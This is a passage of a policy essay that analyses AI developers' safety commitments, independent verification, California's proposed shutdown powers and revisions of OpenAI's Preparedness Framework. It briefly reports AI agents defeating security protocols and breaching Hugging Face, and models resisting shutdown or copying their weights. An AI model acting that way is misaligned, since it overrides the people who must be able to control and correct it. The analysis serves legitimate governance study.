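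The timing of developers' measures could show whether they are trying to forestall a law. If they are, they would announce measures as a bill advanced and let them lapse after it failed, with no new evidence about the risk in between. A developer following the science would change its measures after a new finding, whatever was happening in the legislature.

Public documents will seldom be enough to settle the matter. Researchers would need budgets, records of rejected proposals and interviews with the decision-makers. Crilly and colleagues, who averaged about 21 interviews per company, found that companies under the same pressures decoupled for different reasons, so evidence that one AI developer avoided a cost would not establish that another did.

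## The case for outside checks and for rules written by the state

People who doubt that developers will reform costly practices on their own usually ask for outside oversight. Some would let developers keep writing their own commitments as long as independent people verify them. Others want a public body to set a minimum scope for those commitments, because a developer could pass verification by keeping a narrow promise.

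If a developer's promise to test covered only its flagship model, a verifier would have no commitment to check for a model used only by the developer's engineers. A regulator with the power to decide which models must be tested could order tests of that model too.

### What would make verification credible

Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a division of labour in California's 2025 frontier AI law, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies verify the companies' claims. This is meant to ease a dilemma, because rules made too early may entrench policies that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure in the meantime gives legislators better evidence for later rules. Tino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the report, is also Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

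In July 2026 Yoshino and Lemos, the two Oversight Board members, proposed three conditions for effective oversight:

- The overseers must be independent. The company has to obey their binding decisions and respond publicly to their recommendations. It cannot punish them by withdrawing money, and the body controls its own membership, which should span many countries and cultures.
- The company must not be able to change the standards for its own convenience. Apart from the company's own rules, overseers can use a standard that no company can amend, such as international human rights law.
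- The overseers must publish their decisions, how they reached them and how the company responded. Published decisions create precedents, so outsiders can notice if the body treats two similar cases differently.

They would give the overseers irrevocable funding and fixed, staggered terms, and allow removal only for cause. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust meets these conditions only in part. The Trust is an independent body whose appointees now hold a majority on the company's board. Yoshino and Lemos call it innovative but object that its governing agreement is secret, its trustees serve one-year terms, and shareholders keep poorly understood powers to override it. Zuckerberg's plan to have Meta's directors approve release criteria would probably fail the first condition, since he controls the company.

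A body that met all three conditions could overrule management, which would be a deep reform. The scope of that reform is less certain, because Yoshino and Lemos ask for a "defined remit" but don't specify who should define it. Meta must obey the Oversight Board on whether a post stays up, and a similar body for AI might have binding power only over whether a developer followed its own release procedure. It could then decide release cases well but have no say over a dangerous training run. Yoshino and Lemos consider legislation necessary, though insufficient.

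### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

A shared body could verify several developers' commitments. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him as saying that industry should provide most of its funding, because testing on that scale requires expensive staff and computing power. According to Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, he was open to either a public–private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation, which is run or funded by an industry and sets rules for its members. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms.

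Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first sought a body with federal oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. According to Li's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the federal scheme, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already argued that the leading laboratories must set up a standards body even without government support.

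The companies tentatively call their body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors. It would also specify how the laboratories should carry out their voluntary commitments, which could be its most useful function, because a promise of "adequate" safeguards means little without a test that a developer could fail. But the Authority would start from promises that the companies have already made, and tests of those promises would not cover risks that the promises leave out.

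In September, the working group had not yet decided whether the Authority would test models itself or how it would share that work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal centre that evaluates AI models. Candidates for senior posts reportedly included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden. Membership was also undecided. Li reports that the first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, though the Authority would write the benchmarks for deciding which models need evaluation and could include them later. Stan notes that the Authority's enforcement powers have not been set out. There appears to have been no public news since September of a launch, a chief executive or a list of members.

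### How the plan differs from FINRA

FINRA is a private organisation, but its power comes from federal law. Nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public has to belong to it. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel members, and an expelled firm can no longer act as a broker for the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, can reject or change FINRA's rules and overturn its penalties.

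| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokerage firms that deal with the public | Undecided, with Meta probably outside the first evaluations |
| Government power over its rules | The SEC can reject or change them | None |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not set out |
| Effect of leaving | The firm can no longer deal with the public | The developer can go on selling its models |

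Lenox warns that a member of a voluntary scheme can escape punishment by leaving, which is therefore a risk for the Authority but hardly for FINRA. The SEC can also add a rule against a harmful practice that brokers leave out of their own rules, whereas the Authority would cover only what its members accepted. The public–private version of Hassabis's proposal might have come closer to FINRA, depending on what powers the government received.

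### Capture and barriers to entry

Some of the Authority's critics suspect its founders of using safety to hold back competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel". He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a hostile blog post, makes a similar argument about the White House Accord. The signatories already have safety teams and board committees, so if Congress made the Accord law, they would already comply with rules they had written, while smaller developers would have to pay to build the same structures from scratch.

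Fixed costs do favour large companies. An audit that costs $10 million would take 0.02% of the revenue of a developer with sales of $50 billion, but 20% of the revenue of one with sales of $50 million. The usual remedy is to set a threshold based on what a model can do, such as help someone make a pathogen. Small companies whose models fall below the threshold would pay nothing, and the public would want the others examined. Whoever sets the threshold could still abuse it, which is a good reason to have somebody outside the industry set it.

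The reported membership plan is hard to reconcile with the cartel theory. It would leave Meta out of the first evaluations, so the three founders would bear costs that a large competitor avoided. The founders might still gain if customers or legislators came to treat the Authority's approval as a condition of doing business.

Auditors can also come to depend on the companies they examine. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous, who works for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. He told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories because they want to be hired again. Irrevocable funding of the kind that Yoshino and Lemos propose would reduce this pressure, as would letting someone other than the developer choose the auditor.

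An outside check can also go beyond a developer's own wording if a law requires the assessor to judge the standard itself. Under the July 2026 text of *The Frontier Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026), which Trahan has since revised, licensed organisations would assess whether a very large developer's framework was adequate to achieve "acceptable levels" of protection against catastrophe. The Accord's auditors only have to check that controls work as intended. Someone would still have to define "acceptable", and the assessors would have to do it if the government didn't.

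### California's recommendations

California's Government Operations Agency recommends giving that job to the state. Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned its recommendations in September through *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), in which he cited both attempts to use AI products to make biological weapons and cases of AI agents working to defeat companies' security protocols. Four outside experts and the state's emergency services office advised the agency. The governor's official summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), appeared on 18 November.

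The state would set baseline standards, and companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The summary applies the baseline to "all AI companies", but UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes duties for major developers of advanced models. Licensed verification organisations would turn the standards into test procedures and give state regulators their unredacted findings. The state could revoke the licence of an organisation that lost its independence or expertise. The agency also suggested that officials might assign auditors to companies, which would address the problem Saurous described.

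Developers would need a tested plan for shutting their models down. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, explains that they would have to look for ways a shutdown could fail, such as a model resisting it or copying its weights elsewhere. State officials could order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order once the danger passed and investigate afterwards.

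The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research. If the state judged the risk unacceptable, it could cap that share.

A cap on the share of computing power a company may use for AI research by AI systems has gaps. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and uses 30 for this research, and the state then sets a cap of 20%. The company could move ten units to other work. It could also relabel ten units as product testing and keep using them as before, which is why Wiblin wants the law to define AI research carefully. Or it could double its total to 200 units and use 40 for automated research, more than before the cap.

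These powers would cover training as well as release, and officials could stop a model against the developer's wishes. But CalMatters reports that the recommendations address only catastrophic risk, which California law currently defines as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. They do not cover discrimination, lost jobs or harm to children's mental health. Some of the people behind the recommendations argue that accredited auditors would make it easier to test for those harms later, much as a developer might defend a narrow safety framework as a first step.

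None of this is law yet. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January 2027, has promised to work quickly with the legislature on incident reporting and shutdown authority. Wiblin pointed out that Becerra also welcomed state standards and independent verification but did not mention the cap on self-improvement. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), Newsom has asked Congress and Trump to adopt the framework or treat it as a minimum.

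### Obsolete rules

State rules may be out of date before they take effect. An ordinary California law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. Legislators could bring it into force immediately with a two-thirds majority in both houses. They could also pass it by a simple majority in a special session, and it would then take effect about three months after the session ends. Legal challenges could delay the rules further. Wiblin expects companies to argue that the rules violate free speech or due process, or that California is regulating conduct beyond its borders.

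Even a law passed promptly can become outdated. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warned in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that Congress could lock in a standard that fell behind the technology. The group proposed adding emergency powers, since ordinary standard-setting and verification may be too slow for a sudden danger. Under California's proposed shutdown authority, officials would likewise act on evidence of a present threat, without needing to have predicted it. The state's standards could also stay fairly general while the licensed organisations updated the tests. However, this would let those organisations make the tests easy.

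### Weak state expertise

A government may also lack the people to enforce a minimum. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed federal framework under which CAISI must evaluate models before release but cannot block their release. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer may release the model. Suppose five developers each release six models a year and one evaluation takes a team three weeks. A single team could finish about 17 of the 30 evaluations, and the other 13 models could be released without an evaluation. Two teams would be enough if the releases were spread evenly over the year.

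The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends giving CAISI at least $84 million a year, which could pay for more teams. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* points out that the federal government has classified intelligence, secure computing facilities and weapons expertise that no company can replicate. This is a better argument for federal regulation than for California's plan, since states don't run intelligence agencies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

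Private verification would face the same shortage of qualified evaluators as government verification. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, a government team might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

The effect of a shortage also depends on who bears the burden of proof. With a release deadline, a developer can release its model if the agency hasn't finished examining it in time. Under California's plan, companies would have to prove that they comply, and a court could forbid further development until they did. Some of the 13 unexamined models, including safe ones, might then have to wait, which is the kind of delay Zuckerberg opposes.

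## Whether developers keep the commitments they write

How much outside enforcement developers need depends partly on how well they keep their commitments without it. Researchers have studied whether developers keep them mainly by reading what companies publish, so they know much less about measures that outsiders cannot see.

### The 2023 White House pledge

The most thorough check covers the 2023 White House pledge, which 16 companies had signed by July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the pledge's eight commitments into 30 indicators. They split the commitment on red-teaming, for example, into whether a company tested its models internally, whether it brought in outsiders, and whether the tests covered all the risks named in the pledge. For each company and indicator, two of the researchers separately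 looked for evidence in material the company had published by the end of 2024. They gave one point if the evidence was sufficient and none otherwise.

The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people who each gave points to a random half of the cases would agree about 50% of the time, so 76% is fairly modest. The team blamed much of the disagreement on the pledge's ambiguous wording.

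OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was about 52%, although the figure varies slightly within the published article, up to 54%. No company met all 30 indicators.

The best result, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half the signatories made no models of that kind and got full credit automatically. The worst result was for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best there, each meeting two of the three indicators, and only Anthropic reported having a programme to detect threats from its own staff. Companies also did badly on the commitment to reward outsiders who report faults, with an average of 34% and eight companies at zero.

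Companies that signed earlier scored higher. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that joined that September averaged 45%. Apple signed in July 2024 and had only five months to publish before the cut-off. The first two groups both had more than 15 months, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the July 2023 signatories' business practices already fitted the pledge better.

Inflection's score supports that explanation. It signed in July 2023 but scored 37%, much like the later group. The other six July signatories are the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, and they averaged 74%. Being a large frontier developer therefore seems to have mattered more than signing early. The scores show no sign of the adverse selection that Lenox described, in which the worst performers are the most eager to join, but a proper test would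 also need scores for companies that never signed.

### What a score of zero means

A company can keep a commitment without disclosing that it has done so, and only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, was a promise to publish. For the other seven, a zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence. A company with excellent security for its model weights would therefore score the same as a company with none if neither described its measures. Security is a legitimate reason to withhold some details, but at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security, which suggests that the others could have disclosed more.

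The method works best for promises to report publicly, because a company breaks such a promise if it doesn't publish. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, and all but Apple listed unsuitable uses. But OpenAI, the top scorer overall, did not adequately report its model's limitations or suitable uses, so it missed two of the seven indicators in this group.

The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies deliberately disclosed, not leaks or news reports, and they gave credit for a constructive step even when the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it had partnered with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A company that had tested its models for years before signing got the same credit as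 one that started because of the pledge, so the study can't show how much the pledge changed companies' behaviour.

Companies sometimes overstated their own progress. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on sharing information with governments and other companies by releasing public documents about its models. Salesforce cited its scheme for rewarding people who find security faults, but did not specify that the scheme covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues rejected both claims. They praised Anthropic for a web page that lists each of its commitments beside the actions it has taken, but noted that such a page doesn't prove the company has done enough.

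Scores based on disclosure can also change when conduct doesn't. According to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic measure of how much AI companies reveal about their main models, fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 between 2024 and 2025. Part of the fall may come from new indicators and newly included companies. If companies are publishing less, a repeat of the White House study would find less evidence of compliance even if their conduct hadn't otherwise changed.

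### Promises too vague to break

Some commitments are worded so loosely that no amount of disclosure would show whether a company had kept them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study done at the non-profit research organisation SaferAI, assessed how much 12 companies had committed to do in their safety frameworks. It used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

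The criteria fall into four dimensions. Risk identification means finding dangers and working out how they could cause harm. Risk analysis and evaluation means deciding how much risk is acceptable and which measurements should trigger a response. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The researchers scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, weighted it by how important they judged it, and gave the four dimensions equal weight.

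Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. The exact ranking depends on how the dimensions are weighted. Anthropic's lead comes from governance, where it scored 49% to OpenAI's 35%. If governance counted half as much as each of the other dimensions, OpenAI would lead by 33% to 32%.

Stelling and colleagues identify risk analysis and evaluation as the weakest dimension. Ten of the 12 companies scored below 22% on it. A framework that combined the best provision from any company on every criterion would score 39% on this dimension, compared with 75% on governance. The median score for identifying risks was about as low, at 16%, compared with 17% for analysis and evaluation.

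The low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, which the researchers call aspirational. They accept that AI companies have had much less time than airlines or nuclear operators to develop such practices. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this, but it is a reason to treat G42's score with caution.

Vague wording lowered many of the scores. Companies wrote that they "may consider" an important step or would take it "as appropriate", and often left it unclear who would make the final decision. Suppose a framework requires stronger safeguards once a model gives novices "meaningful uplift" in making a pathogen, and a trial then finds that novices who use the model complete 15% more of the steps than those who don't. Nobody can prove the company wrong whether or not it calls this meaningful. If the framework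 had set the limit at 10%, the company would have to strengthen its safeguards or visibly break its promise.

Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for setting numerical risk thresholds, and none scored more than 10% for setting numerical standards for its safeguards against misuse, such as the maximum share of attempts to bypass them that may succeed. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders will struggle to predict what a company will do, judge whether its plan is adequate, or tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

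A few commitments are specific enough that an outsider with the company's records could check them. OpenAI set one of its thresholds for AI self-improvement at the point where a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. Anthropic specified how often it would test its models, measured in both time and added computing power.

### Grading conduct as well as promises

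The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more of what companies do. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology. For the latest edition, published in July 2026, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, including their own documents and survey answers, safety benchmark results, lawsuits and news reports. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on groups of indicators, and each expert could decide how much weight to give the indicators.

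Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI followed with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they assessed | Public evidence of keeping the 2023 pledge | Strength of the promises in safety frameworks | Safety practices in general |
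| Companies | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Evidence | Companies' own publications to the end of 2024 | The frameworks alone | Publications, survey answers, benchmarks and news to June 2026 |
| Scoring | Yes or no on 30 indicators | 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria | Letter grades from experts, with no fixed weights |
| Range | 13% to 83% | 8% to 34% | F to C+ |

The wider evidence can reveal a gap between policy and practice that a company's own documents would not show. The institute's reviewers thought Meta's whistleblower protection policy was reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred a person from criticising it. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished testing a model only after its own staff had been using it widely for some time. A company could do this and still fully keep a promise to arrange outside testing before release.

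The index has weaknesses too. The institute can't verify most of what companies report and has to assume it is true. Because the experts choose their own weights, readers can't tell how much any single failing lowered a grade. A company that keeps all its own promises could also lose marks for not answering the institute's survey, or for not endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely.

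The index is also not fully independent of SaferAI's assessment, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to grade safety frameworks. Even so, the institute's experts gave Google DeepMind's framework a C and Meta's a C-, whereas SaferAI had scored Meta's higher, by 21% to 20%, partly because Google DeepMind's left more to the company's discretion. However, the two assessments covered different versions, since both companies had updated their frameworks in between.

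### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

A commitment that includes a number should be easier to check. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company said that over the next four years it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to this work. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team.

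Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had at times been "struggling for compute". Later that month, Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team who said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more computing power and that its allocation never came close to 20%. OpenAI does not appear to have published figures that would confirm or refute this.

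The pledge was also less precise than it looked. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in July 2023. It could have reserved 20 units for the team throughout the four years, or it could have spread one year's use of 20 units over the four years, at 5 units a year. If its total capacity had grown to 1,000 units by the fourth year, the team would have had 20 units (2%) under the first reading and 5 units (0.5%) under the second. Someone who remembered only the headline figure of 20% would have expected 200 units.

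In August 2024 Sam Altman described the commitment differently, as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts across the entire company. Those efforts could include far more than the original team's work, such as building filters for products already on sale. OpenAI could therefore meet the later version without having met the earlier one.

On the available evidence, OpenAI probably broke the promise as most people understood it. The public learned this only because staff talked. The promise did at least include a specific number to compare with what the team received.

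### The promise to publish safety frameworks

Anyone can check whether a company has published a document. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025. More companies joined after Seoul. Stelling and colleagues count 12 companies that eventually published a framework and six that promised one but hadn't: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

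Ten of the original 16 signatories had published a framework and four had not. Stelling and colleagues put the other two, IBM and Samsung, in neither group. In its July 2026 index, more than a year after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from Mistral or Zhipu (now Z.ai).

About two-thirds of the companies kept the promise to publish a framework, on time or late, including all the largest American developers that made it. Some published frameworks had little content, however. Cohere's counts as delivered even though it scored 8%, and xAI and Naver scored zero on securing their models because they described so little about how they would do it. The Seoul signatories had also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but all 12 published frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept.

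Developers can break the commitments in their own published frameworks. xAI promised in its framework to share its test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. Companies can also weaken a promise before they have to keep it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports an institute's finding that four leading developers had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

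### Visibility, cost and precision

Companies most reliably keep promises to publish routine information and to join organizations. All 16 White House signatories reported their models' capabilities, and all belonged to an information-sharing consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Far fewer could show that they had shared anything sensitive. The cost ratings in the table are rough judgments that count lost sales and embarrassment as well as money.

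| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it | Can outsiders check it? | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 16 of 16 | Yes | Very low, since it doubles as advertising |
| Join a body for sharing information | 16 of 16 | Yes | Very low |
| Publish a safety framework | 12 of 18 | Yes | Low |
| Share information about risks through such a body | 7 of 16 | Partly | Moderate |
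| Share non-public information with the government | 2 of 16 | Partly | Moderate |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 of 16 | Hardly | High |
| Give 20% of computing power to alignment research | Probably broken by OpenAI | Hardly | Very high |

The table can make visibility look more important than it may be in determining which promises companies keep, because hidden measures would score badly even if every company had adopted them. How difficult a promise is to keep appears to explain the scores equally well, since the promises that are easy to keep are also easy to check.

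It is fairer to compare only promises that outsiders can check. A company that offers rewards for finding faults in its AI systems has to advertise them, or nobody will take part. The promise to offer them is also fairly precise. Yet half the White House signatories scored zero on it, while all of them reported their models' capabilities. Outsiders can check both promises, so visibility can't explain the difference. The most plausible explanation is the burden on the company. The prize money would be trivial for most signatories, but offering it invites strangers to find embarrassing faults, which staff then have to fix.

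The precision of a commitment explains less about whether companies keep it. Rewards for finding faults and OpenAI's 20% computing power pledge were both more specific than a promise to "advance" safety research, but companies often failed to deliver them. Precision mainly helps outsiders notice a failure, as it did with OpenAI's pledge. It can also affect how companies score, because results on a vague indicator depend heavily on how much the scorers require. For example, none of the 16 signatories got the point for supporting initiatives to help citizens understand AI, although such support is neither expensive nor secret.

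Cost is therefore the best explanation so far, but the evidence for it is weak because it covers so few companies and promises. An auditor could test it by inspecting security at the 11 companies that scored zero for protecting model weights. If most of them had strong protections, they would have been keeping an expensive promise without the public being able to tell, and cost would matter much less than the public record suggests.

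## What developers add and drop when they revise their commitments

Compliance scores measure a company's conduct against its current promises, so they miss any promise it has dropped. Comparing successive versions of its commitments shows which promises the company broadened, narrowed or only reworded.

### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

The earliest version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), covered four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research without people. OpenAI scored each risk as low, medium, high or critical, before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if every score after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if none of those scores was critical.

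The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three risks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. A tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons and most of model autonomy to "research categories", which it promises to study but sets no thresholds for. It removed persuasion from the framework.

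| Clause | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to people | Severe harm or death of "many individuals" | Death or grave injury of thousands | Narrower |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Outside the framework | Narrower |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Studied, without thresholds | Narrower |
| Helping anyone at all make a known biological or chemical weapon | Critical | High | Narrower |
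| Tests on fine-tuned models | Required | Depend on the access users will have | Narrower |
| Outside audits of test results | Promised, on a schedule OpenAI sets | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible | Narrower |
| Critical hacking ability | Can exploit unknown flaws in all software | Can exploit them in many well-protected critical systems | Wider |
| Large-scale use by OpenAI's own staff | No specific safeguards against misalignment | Safeguards required once hacking ability is High | Wider |
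| Condition for release | Score of medium or lower after safeguards | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Reworded, with more discretion |

The revision loosened some commitments, but it also made the definition of critical hacking ability easier for a model to meet. This change mattered in September 2026, when OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems, which closely matches the 2025 wording. Under the 2023 wording, OpenAI could have argued that "many" systems fell short of all software. However, both versions include a second test, on planning new kinds of attack, which Astra might have met anyway.

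The condition for release is harder to classify. Both versions allow OpenAI to release a highly capable model once it has added enough safeguards. In 2023 the company checked whether the safeguards were enough by repeating its capability tests with them in place. It later called this approach flawed, reasonably, because a model that refuses to answer test questions may look harmless even if a determined user can get round the refusals. Under the new version, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges each safeguard instead. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the newsletter ailabwatch, describes the new version as clearly better, especially on misaligned models used inside the company. But it criticizes OpenAI for not specifying how sure it must be that the safeguards work, and says the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment".

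### Persuasion leaves OpenAI's framework and enters Google's

In 2023 OpenAI described the highest level of persuasion as a weapon for controlling nation-states. A model as persuasive as someone able to sway a whole country would have scored high, and OpenAI could not have released it until safeguards lowered the score.

OpenAI said it removed persuasion because the category did not fit its criteria, in particular its definition of severe harm. It did not go through the five criteria one by one. The last criterion probably matters most, since a campaign that shifts opinion over several months is neither immediate nor plainly irreversible. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised to handle persuasion instead through its written rules for how models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

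Fortune (2025) reported the objection that OpenAI had made mandatory testing for a danger to democracy voluntary. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's argument unpersuasive and cited an assessment generated by the company's own o3 model that recommended restoring the category. That assessment is weak evidence. The objection Fortune reported is stronger, because the other measures mainly govern what people do with a model after release, and none of them gives OpenAI a test result that would oblige it to hold the model back.

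Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, with thresholds that it calls critical capability levels. The September 2025 version added a level for harmful manipulation, which a model reaches if someone could misuse it to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as the likely result. That version also extended safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

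The two companies had access to much the same science, so immature measurement can't fully explain why one dropped the risk while the other adopted it. They may have disagreed about how severe the harm could be. Google DeepMind's threshold leaves the company to decide what counts as a substantial change in belief and which settings are high-stakes. Adding the category widened the scope of its framework, but an outsider would struggle to show that a model had crossed the threshold.

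Harmful manipulation returned to OpenAI's documents in May 2026 as one of four risk categories in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law. OpenAI describes three capability tiers for each of the other categories but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. A legal requirement therefore seems to have led OpenAI to list manipulation again, but not to restore a threshold that could delay a release.

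The two documents also set very different thresholds for a disaster. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal document covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An attack on a power grid that killed 200 people and caused $5 billion in damage would meet the second definition but not the first.

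### Tests on fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Someone who wanted help with a pathogen could fine-tune a general model on virology papers and remove its tendency to refuse. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test both the base model and versions it had fine-tuned for a particular misuse, to examine the worst case it knew of.

The 2025 version requires tests to match the access users will have. For example, if OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, it would test a fine-tuned version. For other models, it tests a version that rarely refuses on safety grounds, with the best available tools. The tests are meant to approximate what a real attacker could do, and an attacker who can reach a model only through OpenAI's website can't retrain it.

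Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves 40% of a set of laboratory problems with its refusals removed and 60% after fine-tuning, and that OpenAI treats 50% as a sign that the model has reached a threshold. The 60% score would count under the 2023 promise, so the model would show that sign. Under the 2025 version, only the 40% score would count, unless OpenAI planned to release the weights or let customers fine-tune the model. That lower score is reassuring only if nobody steals the weights, so the change makes weight security more important. Signatories of the 2023 White House pledge had shown less evidence of meeting their commitment on weight security than any other.

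Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, complained publicly that the company's list of changes did not mention that a requirement had become conditional. The list mentions testing methods, but only as an item that provides "more detail" on how OpenAI draws out a model's full abilities. A reader would have to compare the two versions to discover the change.

### A rewrite that OpenAI has announced but apparently not published

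In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it had no models with Critical capabilities and expected to update the document again before it built one, but it did not do so in time. On 18 August 2026, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework to bring together safeguards across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite already under way. OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were part of a general tightening as models improved, not only a reaction to the breach. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had concluded that the framework no longer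 fitted the systems it was building.

Two weeks later OpenAI rated Astra Critical under the old framework. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework" to codify its new training practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) explains how the company reviews models at each stage, but OpenAI appears not to have released a new version of the framework itself by early December.

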